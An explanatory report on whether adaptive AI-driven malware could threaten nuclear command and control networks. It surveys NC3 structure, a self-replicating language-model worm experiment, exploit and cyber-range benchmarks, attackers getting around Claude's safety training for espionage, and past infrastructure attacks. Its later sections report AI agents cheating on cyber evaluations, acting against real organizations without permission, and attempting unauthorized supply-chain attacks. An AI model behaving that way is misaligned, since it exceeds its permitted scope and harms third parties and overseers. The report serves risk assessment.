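# Adaptive, agentic malware as a threat to nuclear command and control networks

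## What are nuclear command networks and agentic malware?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Agentic malware is malicious software in which an AI model plans steps, observes the results and changes its approach without a human directing each step. The worry is that such malware could get into a nuclear command network and do harm there. Nobody has publicly reported an autonomous attack on such a network. Governments keep most details of their networks secret, so public writing on the subject combines documented fact, inference from similar systems and some guesswork.

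Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems. The extra five are presumably the NATO members that host American bombs, which Chatham House's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication* lists as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States publishes a good deal about its network, and most general accounts of NC3 rely on American documents.

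### The five functions

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines the five functions into which the US Department of Defense divides the work of NC3. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces from sensors, field commanders, secret intelligence and open sources. Planning means preparing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons. Decision making covers review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving those weapons. Force direction means carrying out the decision, which includes stopping an operation or disabling a weapon as well as firing one. Force management is the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

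In the short talk *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Reiner, the head of a Californian security think tank, stresses that much of NC3 has little to do with launching anything. It also includes surveillance, intelligence analysis and the communications links between them. An intruder who altered a maintenance record or a planning file would therefore be inside NC3 but still far from any launch order.

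### One warning and one order

Suppose a missile lifts off from Russia. American infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and ground radars then track it. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a 2020 Department of Defense handbook, divides what happens next into four steps. In surveillance, the sensors detect the event and report it. In correlation, staff and computers combine those reports with one another and with intelligence. In warning, automated displays show the event while staff confer by voice with the sensor sites to check the data. In assessment, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that guards North American airspace, judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

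That judgement draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official term, "dual phenomenology". It is meant to keep a single broken instrument from causing a false warning (an indication of nuclear attack when none is under way), because a fault in an infrared satellite is unlikely to show up in a radar at the same moment.

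The assessment then goes over an emergency conference line to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a separate note on the authority to launch, the Congressional Research Service puts a missile's flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Detection, assessment and transmission take up some of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

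An order to use US nuclear weapons travels down from the president, who alone can authorize it. Advisers may argue, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the decision. The president chooses from prepared plans in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, or asks for a new plan if there is time. He proves his identity by reading out codes, reportedly from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The order then passes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the Nebraska headquarters that runs the nuclear forces. STRATCOM's operations center sends Emergency Action Messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines, whose crews check that the message is authentic before they act on it. If an attack has destroyed the command centers on the ground, aircraft can take over. One of them, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines and can itself launch land-based missiles.

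Warnings sent up to leaders and launch orders sent down from them depend on computers in different ways. Leaders learn about an incoming missile only through sensors, displays and spoken reports from other people. After they order a launch, several people must act before any missile leaves its silo.

### Always and never

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or an unauthorized order. Specialists call this the always/never requirement.

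The demands conflict, and Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes the conflict in terms of readiness. Weapons that can be launched at a moment's notice or are controlled by an automatic trigger are more likely to go off by mistake, while heavily safeguarded weapons that are disconnected from the command system in peacetime are more likely to be useless or destroyed by the time a real order comes. Each individual protection involves the same tradeoff. For example, a check that rejects doubtful messages makes a crew less likely to obey a false order but more likely to ignore a true one sent over damaged equipment during a war.

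Malicious software can undermine both the requirement that nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and the requirement that they never be used otherwise. An intruder who disables an enemy's network threatens the "always", while one who corrupts data or confuses operators threatens the "never", possibly without meaning to. Lindsay argues that hackers, being human, make mistakes in systems whose behavior even the owners do not fully understand.

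Soviet designers working on a new command system from the late 1960s aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) cites an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces as the source for this criterion. It was a design target, and nobody can measure a probability that small. The designers also had no reason at the time to consider software that searches for its own way into a system.

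### A patchwork that differs from state to state

The United States commands its nuclear forces through many separate systems rather than a single network. They are usually estimated at about 250, on the ground, in the air and in space, and are spread over several military services and commands. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Their ages vary widely. The E-4B, the president's flying command post, is a Boeing 747 from the 1970s; the Navy received the first E-6 relay aircraft in 1989; the hardened communications satellites date from 2010 onward and the current infrared warning satellites from 2011. Cortino and Murphy trace the oldest layer to a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic, finished in 1957, and call today's system a "patchwork" that grew by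 additions and never had an overall design.

The number and variety of these systems both hinder and help an intruder. Getting into one of the 250 systems is far from getting into all of them, and knowledge of a 1970s aircraft is no help with a modern satellite terminal. But the systems also have many connections between them. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that most also serve ordinary military operations, an overlap specialists call entanglement. The Department of Defense now requires modern NC3 equipment to be able to run on "internet-like networks". How far physical separation from other networks protects the rest is a separate question.

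Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States, as states with vast, old systems and a single decision-maker at the top. They describe China's system as simpler and newer, with no Cold War hardware to work around. In their account, India and Pakistan have centralized systems under collective bodies, with fewer command hubs, so the loss of one is more likely to matter.

Russian specialists describe that last point rather differently. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each carry a briefcase terminal known as Cheget, and that missile command posts need a code from at least two of the three. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone, but adds that there is no reliable information on exactly who has to take part.

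Podvig also describes a stage that the American procedure, as publicly described, does not have. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before anyone gave the launch order. Podvig believes the basic arrangement survives, although since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the grounds for nuclear use.

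Waiting for explosions is risky because they might kill the leaders. The Soviet Union addressed this risk with Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand. Blair (1993) wrote in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. According to a 2009 Wired account, summarized by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one man in a bunker would instead make the final decision. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that AI software is at the system's core, but notes that it is unconfirmed.

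Podvig's account is the most careful of these. He describes Perimeter as a communication system whose special command missiles carry the launch order directly to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The United States once had a rocket for a similar purpose. The preliminary command authorizes a reserve command post to give the launch order only if its crew has confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the post would issue the order automatically, but Soviet documents show that the idea lacked leadership support and that the system never operated that way. It is unknown how much freedom the reserve post's crew would have.

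Britain has the same fear of losing its leadership but a much simpler system for dealing with it. All its nuclear weapons are on submarines. Only the prime minister can order a nuclear strike, according to The Japan Times (2025). Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which the Arms Control Association's *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* describes as final orders to the submarine commanders in case London appears to have been destroyed. British warheads have no permissive action link, a device that prevents a weapon from being armed without the correct code. A commander with the crew's support could therefore launch without a code from shore, according to the UK Defence Journal. This arrangement favors "always" and relies on the crew's discipline for "never". An intruder in a computer network ashore would also find no launch code to steal.

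Conclusions about one state's network do not apply to another's, and the American network, which is the best documented, may not be the most exposed.

### Malware and AI agents

Malware is software written to act on a computer against its owner's wishes, for instance to steal files, spy on users or damage equipment. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Malware often gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they are not permitted to do. The flaw can be a programming error or a careless setting. A vulnerability is called a zero-day when the people who could fix it do not know about it, and so have had zero days to repair it.

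Intruders often don't need zero-days. In January 2009 the Conficker worm spread through the French navy's internal network because, according to Chatham House, the navy had failed to install updates that Microsoft had already released.

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, with the means to act. The model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program runs the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, repeatedly. For example, suppose someone gives an agent the goal of finding out why a company's website is down. The model writes a plan to read the error log and then check the database. The program carries out the first action, opening the log, and returns its contents to the model as an observation. The log shows that the disk is full, so the model revises its plan and proposes clearing out old files instead of checking the database. The loop continues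 until the website works or the agent gives up.

An agent with a hostile goal runs the same loop. Ordinary malware relies on guesses its author made about the target when writing it, and where those guesses are wrong, it tends to stall, or to break something and expose itself. Chatham House gives this as one reason attacks on NC3 are hard, because attackers may have to rework their software if the defenders change a configuration. An agent could in principle make some of those adjustments on the spot, but whether it could do so on rare military equipment with no public manuals is a matter of inference. The agent's model also has to run either on a distant server that the malware contacts or on a machine within reach. The second option would probably require an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so no provider could switch it off.

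Agentic malware is different from AI that a military installs in its own systems, though articles often discuss both. An agent that a military installs starts with access that an intruder would first have to gain. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already underway.

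### How much the software does alone

People in this field use "autonomous" loosely, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of autonomy. A fixed program follows instructions that a person wrote in advance. It may be elaborate, and a worm may spread around the world without anyone controlling it, but it cannot devise steps that its author left out. In a supervised AI system, the model does much of the work while people choose the target, review the results and intervene at important moments. Without them, the operation eventually stops. A self-spreading AI system chooses its own steps, copies itself to new machines and continues without anyone approving or monitoring its actions.

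Conficker spread independently but had no judgement, whereas a supervised agent has some judgement but little independence. The self-spreading system would have both, and of the three it most needs evidence before anyone treats it as a present danger to NC3. The term agentic malware covers both self-spreading and supervised systems, provided that human attackers do not direct each step.

### Where the threat could come from

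States have the clearest motives for attacking nuclear command networks. According to Lindsay, they could do it to gather intelligence in peacetime, or to try to stop an enemy's nuclear forces from working in wartime. They also have the means. According to Chatham House, an attacker would need to map the system, understand how its parts depend on one another, find entry points, disable the backups, and then build and test a program that works against all of it. It estimates that this takes so much money, skill and time that few could attempt it. That estimate assumes that people do the work. If AI agents come to do much of it, the number of capable attackers could grow.

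Criminal and terrorist groups are the obvious candidates for that growth. Criminals are already successful at breaking into computers, which requires no enrichment plant or missile factory. Most of them want money and have no reason to seek out a nuclear command system, so they are more likely to cause harm by accident, if malware meant for a supplier or an ordinary military office spreads further than they intended. A terrorist group might want a catastrophe. Lindsay allows for such nihilists when discussing the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but also writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated".

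The remaining possibility is an AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended it to have. This could be an agent that takes its instructions too far, or one whose training gave it aims its developers did not want and failed to notice. Shanahan warns that agents that take initiative and act without oversight are hard to predict or control, and Reiner mentions their apparently growing ability to hide what they are doing. Both are discussing agents in general, and it is conjecture that one would enter a nuclear command network in pursuit of such a goal. This case needs separate treatment because the usual remedies assume a human opponent. A government can threaten another government with retaliation or arrest a criminal, but neither works on a program. A state could also cause this itself if it released a self-spreading agent against an enemy and then could not recall it.

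## What have autonomous AI attackers already done?

In laboratories, AI systems have broken into networks and copied themselves from one machine to the next without human direction. In the best-documented attack on real organizations, however, people intervened at the important moments, so the AI was closer to a supervised system than to one that spreads by itself. There is no public evidence that any AI attacker has entered a classified network, let alone one that carries nuclear orders.

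### A worm that works out its own attacks

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops spreading once machine owners patch the flaws those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a worm containing a language model could spread without a fixed set of attacks. Most of the researchers work at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute (a Canadian center for AI research) or the University of Cambridge.

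The agent uses an open-weight model from 2025, with no extra training, that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. A program built around the model lets it examine another machine, form a hypothesis about its weakness, try an attack and revise the hypothesis if the attack fails. After a successful attack, the agent copies itself to the new machine, and the copy looks for more targets.

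The test network consisted of 33 virtual machines, or simulated computers. It imitated a company's network, with Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices, but had no connection to the outside world. The researchers gave every machine at least one known type of flaw. Some flaws were published programming errors, and others were careless settings, such as an unchanged default password.

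The team ran the experiment 15 times, each time releasing the worm from one machine and leaving it alone for seven days. On average, it correctly identified the vulnerability on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, about 62 percent of the network. In some runs, the worm copied itself for seven generations.

The agent found the right flaw in 82 percent of attempts but exploited it in only 44 percent. Most of the failures came from faulty code rather than a wrong idea. It had particular trouble with Windows and complicated websites. The worm made up for these failures through repeated attempts. When one copy failed to break into a machine, another could try later with a different approach, and the copies shared what they had learned.

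Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public advisories while it ran, and it took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it needed only a single document with published instructions. These were not zero-days, but the result means that a model can exploit vulnerabilities disclosed after its training, and that owners have less time to patch a flaw once it is public. The French navy's trouble with Conficker in 2009 began with a delay in patching a publicly known flaw.

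Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install its AI model on any captured machine with a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines then send their queries to that machine, so the attacker doesn't pay for the computing. In the 15 main runs, however, the researchers supplied the computing from their own shared pool. They tested the installation of the model separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. A worm built this way still needs a powerful modern chip on some machine it can reach, and much of the older equipment in nuclear command networks presumably doesn't have one.

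People also contributed more than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install its software on a new machine, so the researchers wrote tools for that job. With those tools, the agent copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had exploited. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm's performance depended more on the program around the model than on the model's raw ability. Somebody has to write that program, and the published study leaves out the details that would help.

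Several times, the agent changed its own code after a failed attempt. The team had put its containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach them. The team also checked each machine directly, because a worm that can rewrite itself may not keep an accurate log.

The network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software, active firewall or security staff. The worm was also slow. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target took hundreds of queries to the model. A worm with a fixed attack can spread far faster. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would conceal the worm, and it left consistent traces that ordinary monitoring could pick up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)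 interprets the experiment as better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. That seems right, and an intruder in a military network would need both to adapt and to stay hidden.

In experiments separate from the worm study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that current open-weight models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there. The strongest commercial models succeeded substantially more often on the same targets. The paper distinguishes a worm that someone releases deliberately from an agent that starts copying itself on its own. It finds extra barriers in the second case but does not treat them as fixed, partly because small open-weight models are improving quickly.

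### From a known flaw to a working attack

When first discovered, many programming errors do no more than crash a program, and turning that crash into control of the machine takes skilled people a lot of work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do this work on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

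In each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret from a protected location. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the attacker used the intended flaw and not an easier way in. Human experts reviewed a sample of 58 attempts and agreed with one AI judge on all of them and with another on 56.

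In May 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also almost the only models to solve kernel tasks. These are the hardest tasks because the kernel behaves differently across configurations and gives an attacker little information after a crash.

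The researchers obtained these scores without the standard defenses that come with modern software. When they repeated the successful attacks with those defenses on, most failed. Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120, but four of the five weaker models no longer succeeded in any.

Mythos Preview fetched the secret in another 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in another 90, but these attacks did not count because the agents used a different flaw from the one in their instructions. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it concluded that the given flaw was a dead end and looked for a new one. Such an attacker is harder to plan for, because repairing one known flaw may not stop it.

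The best score on ExploitGym rose from about one task in six in May to nearly half in early November. OpenAI reports 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) covers the newest result, from a model that OpenAI built for security work and released in early November. The comparison is rough, because different testers may allow different amounts of time and computing. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may have seen old vulnerabilities during training, which would inflate their scores.

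Other tests show a similar rise. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models against real systems, describes an evaluation it worked on with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber also identified 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser, so the newest models do not need someone else to find a flaw first.

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI gives the model only to authorized security researchers. OpenAI's public models have filters against cyber use, and ExploitGym offers some evidence that these filters work. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on and used ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any of the tasks. But this safeguard works only while the model stays on the company's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can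 run it without such a filter.

It is hard to say what an ExploitGym score means for a nuclear command network, because the test covers widely used software and the agent can read the source code. Some military systems also run commercial software, and the results may apply fairly directly to them. The results probably apply poorly to rare equipment with secret code, though how poorly is a guess.

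### Whole attacks on simulated networks

An exploit gives access to one machine, but an intruder also has to find a way through the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and keep track of it all for hours or days. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measures how well AI agents can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from beginning to end.

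AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Its "Cooling Tower" range simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no AI model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

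These results show what an agent can do once it is inside a network where nobody is looking for it. The agents were given access at the start, so they did not have to get past the network's outer defenses. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

The institute also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task the best models could finish 80 percent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The estimates for these two models are uncertain because the test was too easy for them. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more,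 and the models solved nearly all of those.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, which answers one of the main objections to both the earlier ranges and the worm study. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help.

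GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

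Chatham House judged that only a few attackers could afford to get into a nuclear command system, partly because skilled labor is expensive. The fifty-dollar attack makes that part of its judgment look out of date. But that money paid for an attack on a simulated company, and did not cover any of the espionage an attacker would need just to learn how a secret military network is built.

Zero Energy has its own weaknesses as evidence. AISI had turned the models' safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the agent a head start, according to Thesis9. It would help to know how often the models would have succeeded without the error. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successors succeeded in every completed run, and that change is too large to put down to luck. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a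 response* (2026) treats the progress of these models as a reason for every organization to reconsider its risks.

Agents sometimes cheat to reach the goal of a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes a score a less reliable measure of skill at the intended task. It also raises the concern that an agent might take any available shortcut in a real intrusion, where it has no test rules to follow.

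There is a little evidence from real networks. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, an agent system that outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers (people whom organizations hire to break into their own systems) on a live corporate network. They also cite a 2025 risk assessment in which none of 17 models could carry out a complete attack against state-of-the-art defenses. Those models are now well behind the best, so the assessment is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do against the same defenses.

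The models that solved Zero Energy run on OpenAI's servers, so self-sufficient malware would need an open-weight model. AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will be available to download in the first half of 2027. AISI warns against relying on this projection, because its comparison cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvements that began with Mythos Preview. The strongest open-weight models also tend to need far more hardware than the single GPU that was enough for the worm.

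### Attacks on real organizations

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack other organizations. The company attributed the campaign to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Guan and colleagues call it the first documented large-scale espionage operation run mostly by an AI system.

The attackers first had to get around Claude's safety training. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including examining the targets' networks, writing attack code, collecting passwords and copying data out. People stepped in at only four to six critical decision points in each campaign. Anthropic could observe the attack because Claude was running on its servers, but it is the only source for these numbers.

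This was supervised agentic malware. The AI did eighty to ninety percent of the work, but people can keep control of an attack through a handful of decisions, such as whom to attack, whether to go from looking at a network to breaking into it, and what to steal.

In July 2026, an attack on Taiwan's government mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took about 2,500 records over four days. It has been described as "fully autonomous", but the ministry described a hybrid operation involving both people and AI. The two descriptions could refer to different parts of the attack, since people may well have chosen the target and started software that then ran for four days without instructions. The ministry's account is safer to rely on, and it implies that the attack was similar to the 2025 campaign but faster, rather than the first self-directed attack on a government.

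The most serious targets reported so far are US federal networks. The New York Times reported on December 4, 2026, that, according to US officials, hackers linked to China were probably behind several recent breaches of these networks and had probably used an AI tool called ARTEX.

*China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that a Chinese engineer released ARTEX in the summer of 2026 as a defensive product, so that organizations could test their own security. Others later adapted it for attacks. It automates the stages of an intrusion, from the first look at a network to the theft of data, so a small team can attack many organizations at once. Its author withdrew it on October 8 but could not recall the copies other people already had. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that modified versions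 and a paid edition were still in use in late November, and that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in.

The officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into a system that the CIA and other intelligence agencies use to analyze public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The other reported targets were Department of Agriculture networks and the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database that police across the country use for criminal records. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) notes that some of the intrusions remain unconfirmed. The Chinese Embassy rejected the allegations, and the severity of the breaches is still unclear, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of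 CIA platform*.

It would not be surprising if Chinese hackers used an AI tool. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, quotes a fellow of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who describes them as "often some of the first" to take up new tools. But there is no breakdown of what the AI did and what humans did, like the one Anthropic published for the 2025 campaign. Knowing what ARTEX can automate doesn't establish how much of the work it did at the CIA or the FBI, or how often its users had to help it.

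Nothing public establishes that the hackers entered a classified network. The system the CIA uses was an unclassified one for studying open sources. The FBI database serves ordinary police work, and the reports about the Department of Agriculture mention no classified system. One version of the headline on The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* calls the CIA and FBI systems "classified", but that conflicts with more specific accounts of what the officials said and looks like an error. Investigators may know of something worse and be keeping it secret.

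These breaches were further from nuclear command than the victims' names suggest. The CIA and the FBI have many computer systems, and those that handle public information or police records are easier to reach than those that handle secrets. The breaches do show that attackers with AI tools are already targeting the American national security establishment and, if the officials are right, that they can reach some of its less protected systems.

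During security tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic also entered the systems of real organizations, which the testers had not intended. AISI disclosed an incident in its own testing in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission.

The agents in AISI's incident were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so the case looks more like an agent taking its instructions too far than one pursuing a secret plan. AISI has nonetheless examined the model's behavior as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026, AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unauthorized attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach victims through software they get from others, so they can hit organizations that neither the agent nor its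 operator had thought of as targets.

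## What do past attacks on infrastructure and military networks show?

Human teams carried out the best-known cyberattacks on power grids, industrial plants and military equipment, most of them before AI agents existed. These cases show which parts of an attack are easy and which take years, and therefore where an AI agent might help an attacker. They are the closest substitute for direct evidence about nuclear command networks, since nobody has published an account of a destructive attack on one.

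### Damage behind normal readings

The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz without a connection to a human operator. Journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so its developers had to program every decision into the worm beforehand. On each computer it reached, Stuxnet checked whether the industrial equipment matched that at Natanz. If it didn't, the worm could still spread but did not sabotage anything.

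On equipment that matched its target, an early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later version changed their speed. Both acted only occasionally, so the machines seemed to be wearing out. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analyzed the code, found that the early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during an attack, so the engineers in the control room saw a plant that appeared to be running normally.

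The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear program, estimated that Natanz lost about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. A copy of an early version of Stuxnet, the malware used against Natanz, was in circulation by November 2007. A Belarusian antivirus company found a later version only in June 2010, after an Iranian customer complained about computers that kept restarting.

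The antivirus company Symantec guessed that Stuxnet's code took five to ten core developers about six months. That figure leaves out the spying needed to learn how Natanz worked and the rehearsals, which according to The New York Times took place in Israel on centrifuges like Iran's. Lindsay argued in a 2013 article on Stuxnet that the operation only modestly delayed the Iranian program. Stuxnet had no judgement by the standards of today's AI agents, but it could work on its own because its developers already knew the plant.

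Attackers have since needed much less preparation to hide danger from operators. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies describe attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and motors. At one American site, the hackers loaded a program that kept the controller's routine functions but overrode the instructions that held equipment within safe limits. Their changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The owners had left these controllers reachable from the internet, and the hackers could copy the existing program and study it. The agencies mention some disruption and financial loss, but no wrecked machinery like that at Natanz.

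### Blackouts that people reversed by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout from a cyberattack. The intruders had got in through email attachments at least six months earlier, and had used the time to collect passwords and learn the control software. To cut the power, they operated the companies' own controls manually from a distance. Staff at one company watched a cursor move on its own, opening one circuit breaker after another. The attackers also damaged communications equipment at the substations and flooded a customer telephone line with calls.

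Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers manually, restoring power within six hours, but the damaged control systems took months to repair. Some accounts of this attack are unreliable. For example, ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* gives the number affected as 250,000 but wrongly calls the attack "Stuxnet", the name of unrelated malware.

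On December 17, 2016, a second attack hit a transmission substation outside Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. This time the malware, which researchers call Industroyer, could issue commands to the breakers itself, without anyone moving a cursor. The security company Dragos re-examined it in 2019 and concluded that the attackers had probably intended to do much more harm than an hour-long outage. Dragos believed they also tried to disable the devices that protect the grid from electrical faults, so that engineers would damage their own equipment when they restored power. That part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks.

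The 2015 attackers could see what the breakers were doing and respond. The 2016 malware automated the work, but it couldn't detect or correct its developers' mistake. An AI agent could in principle automate an attack and also respond to problems as they arose.

### A safety system that gave the intruders away

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These separate computers are the plant's last line of defense, and shut the process down if pressures or temperatures become dangerous. The attackers' malware, now called Triton, could reprogram the controllers. Disabling them could let an ordinary fault lead to an explosion or a release of poisonous gas, though it isn't known whether the attackers intended that.

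The controllers ran the same calculations on several processors and compared the results. Triton's changes caused a mismatch, so the controllers shut down the plant, as designed. This apparently first happened in June 2017, when engineers blamed a mechanical fault. Investigators found the malware only after a second shutdown in August. Later press reports traced the intruders' presence in the company's network back to 2014, which would make the dwell time (the time an intruder spends in a network before discovery) about three years.

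Even after those years, the attackers accidentally tripped the system they were trying to disable. They had to work out the proprietary language the controllers used to communicate, probably by practicing on a unit they had bought. A physical key on the controller could have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the wrong position. The FBI still advises owners of some industrial controllers to check the equivalent switch.

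### Access kept for years

In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it calls Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water companies, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large US air and naval bases. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies wrote that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and tools already installed on the victims' computers, which left little malware to find. The hackers were in the network of one small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days.

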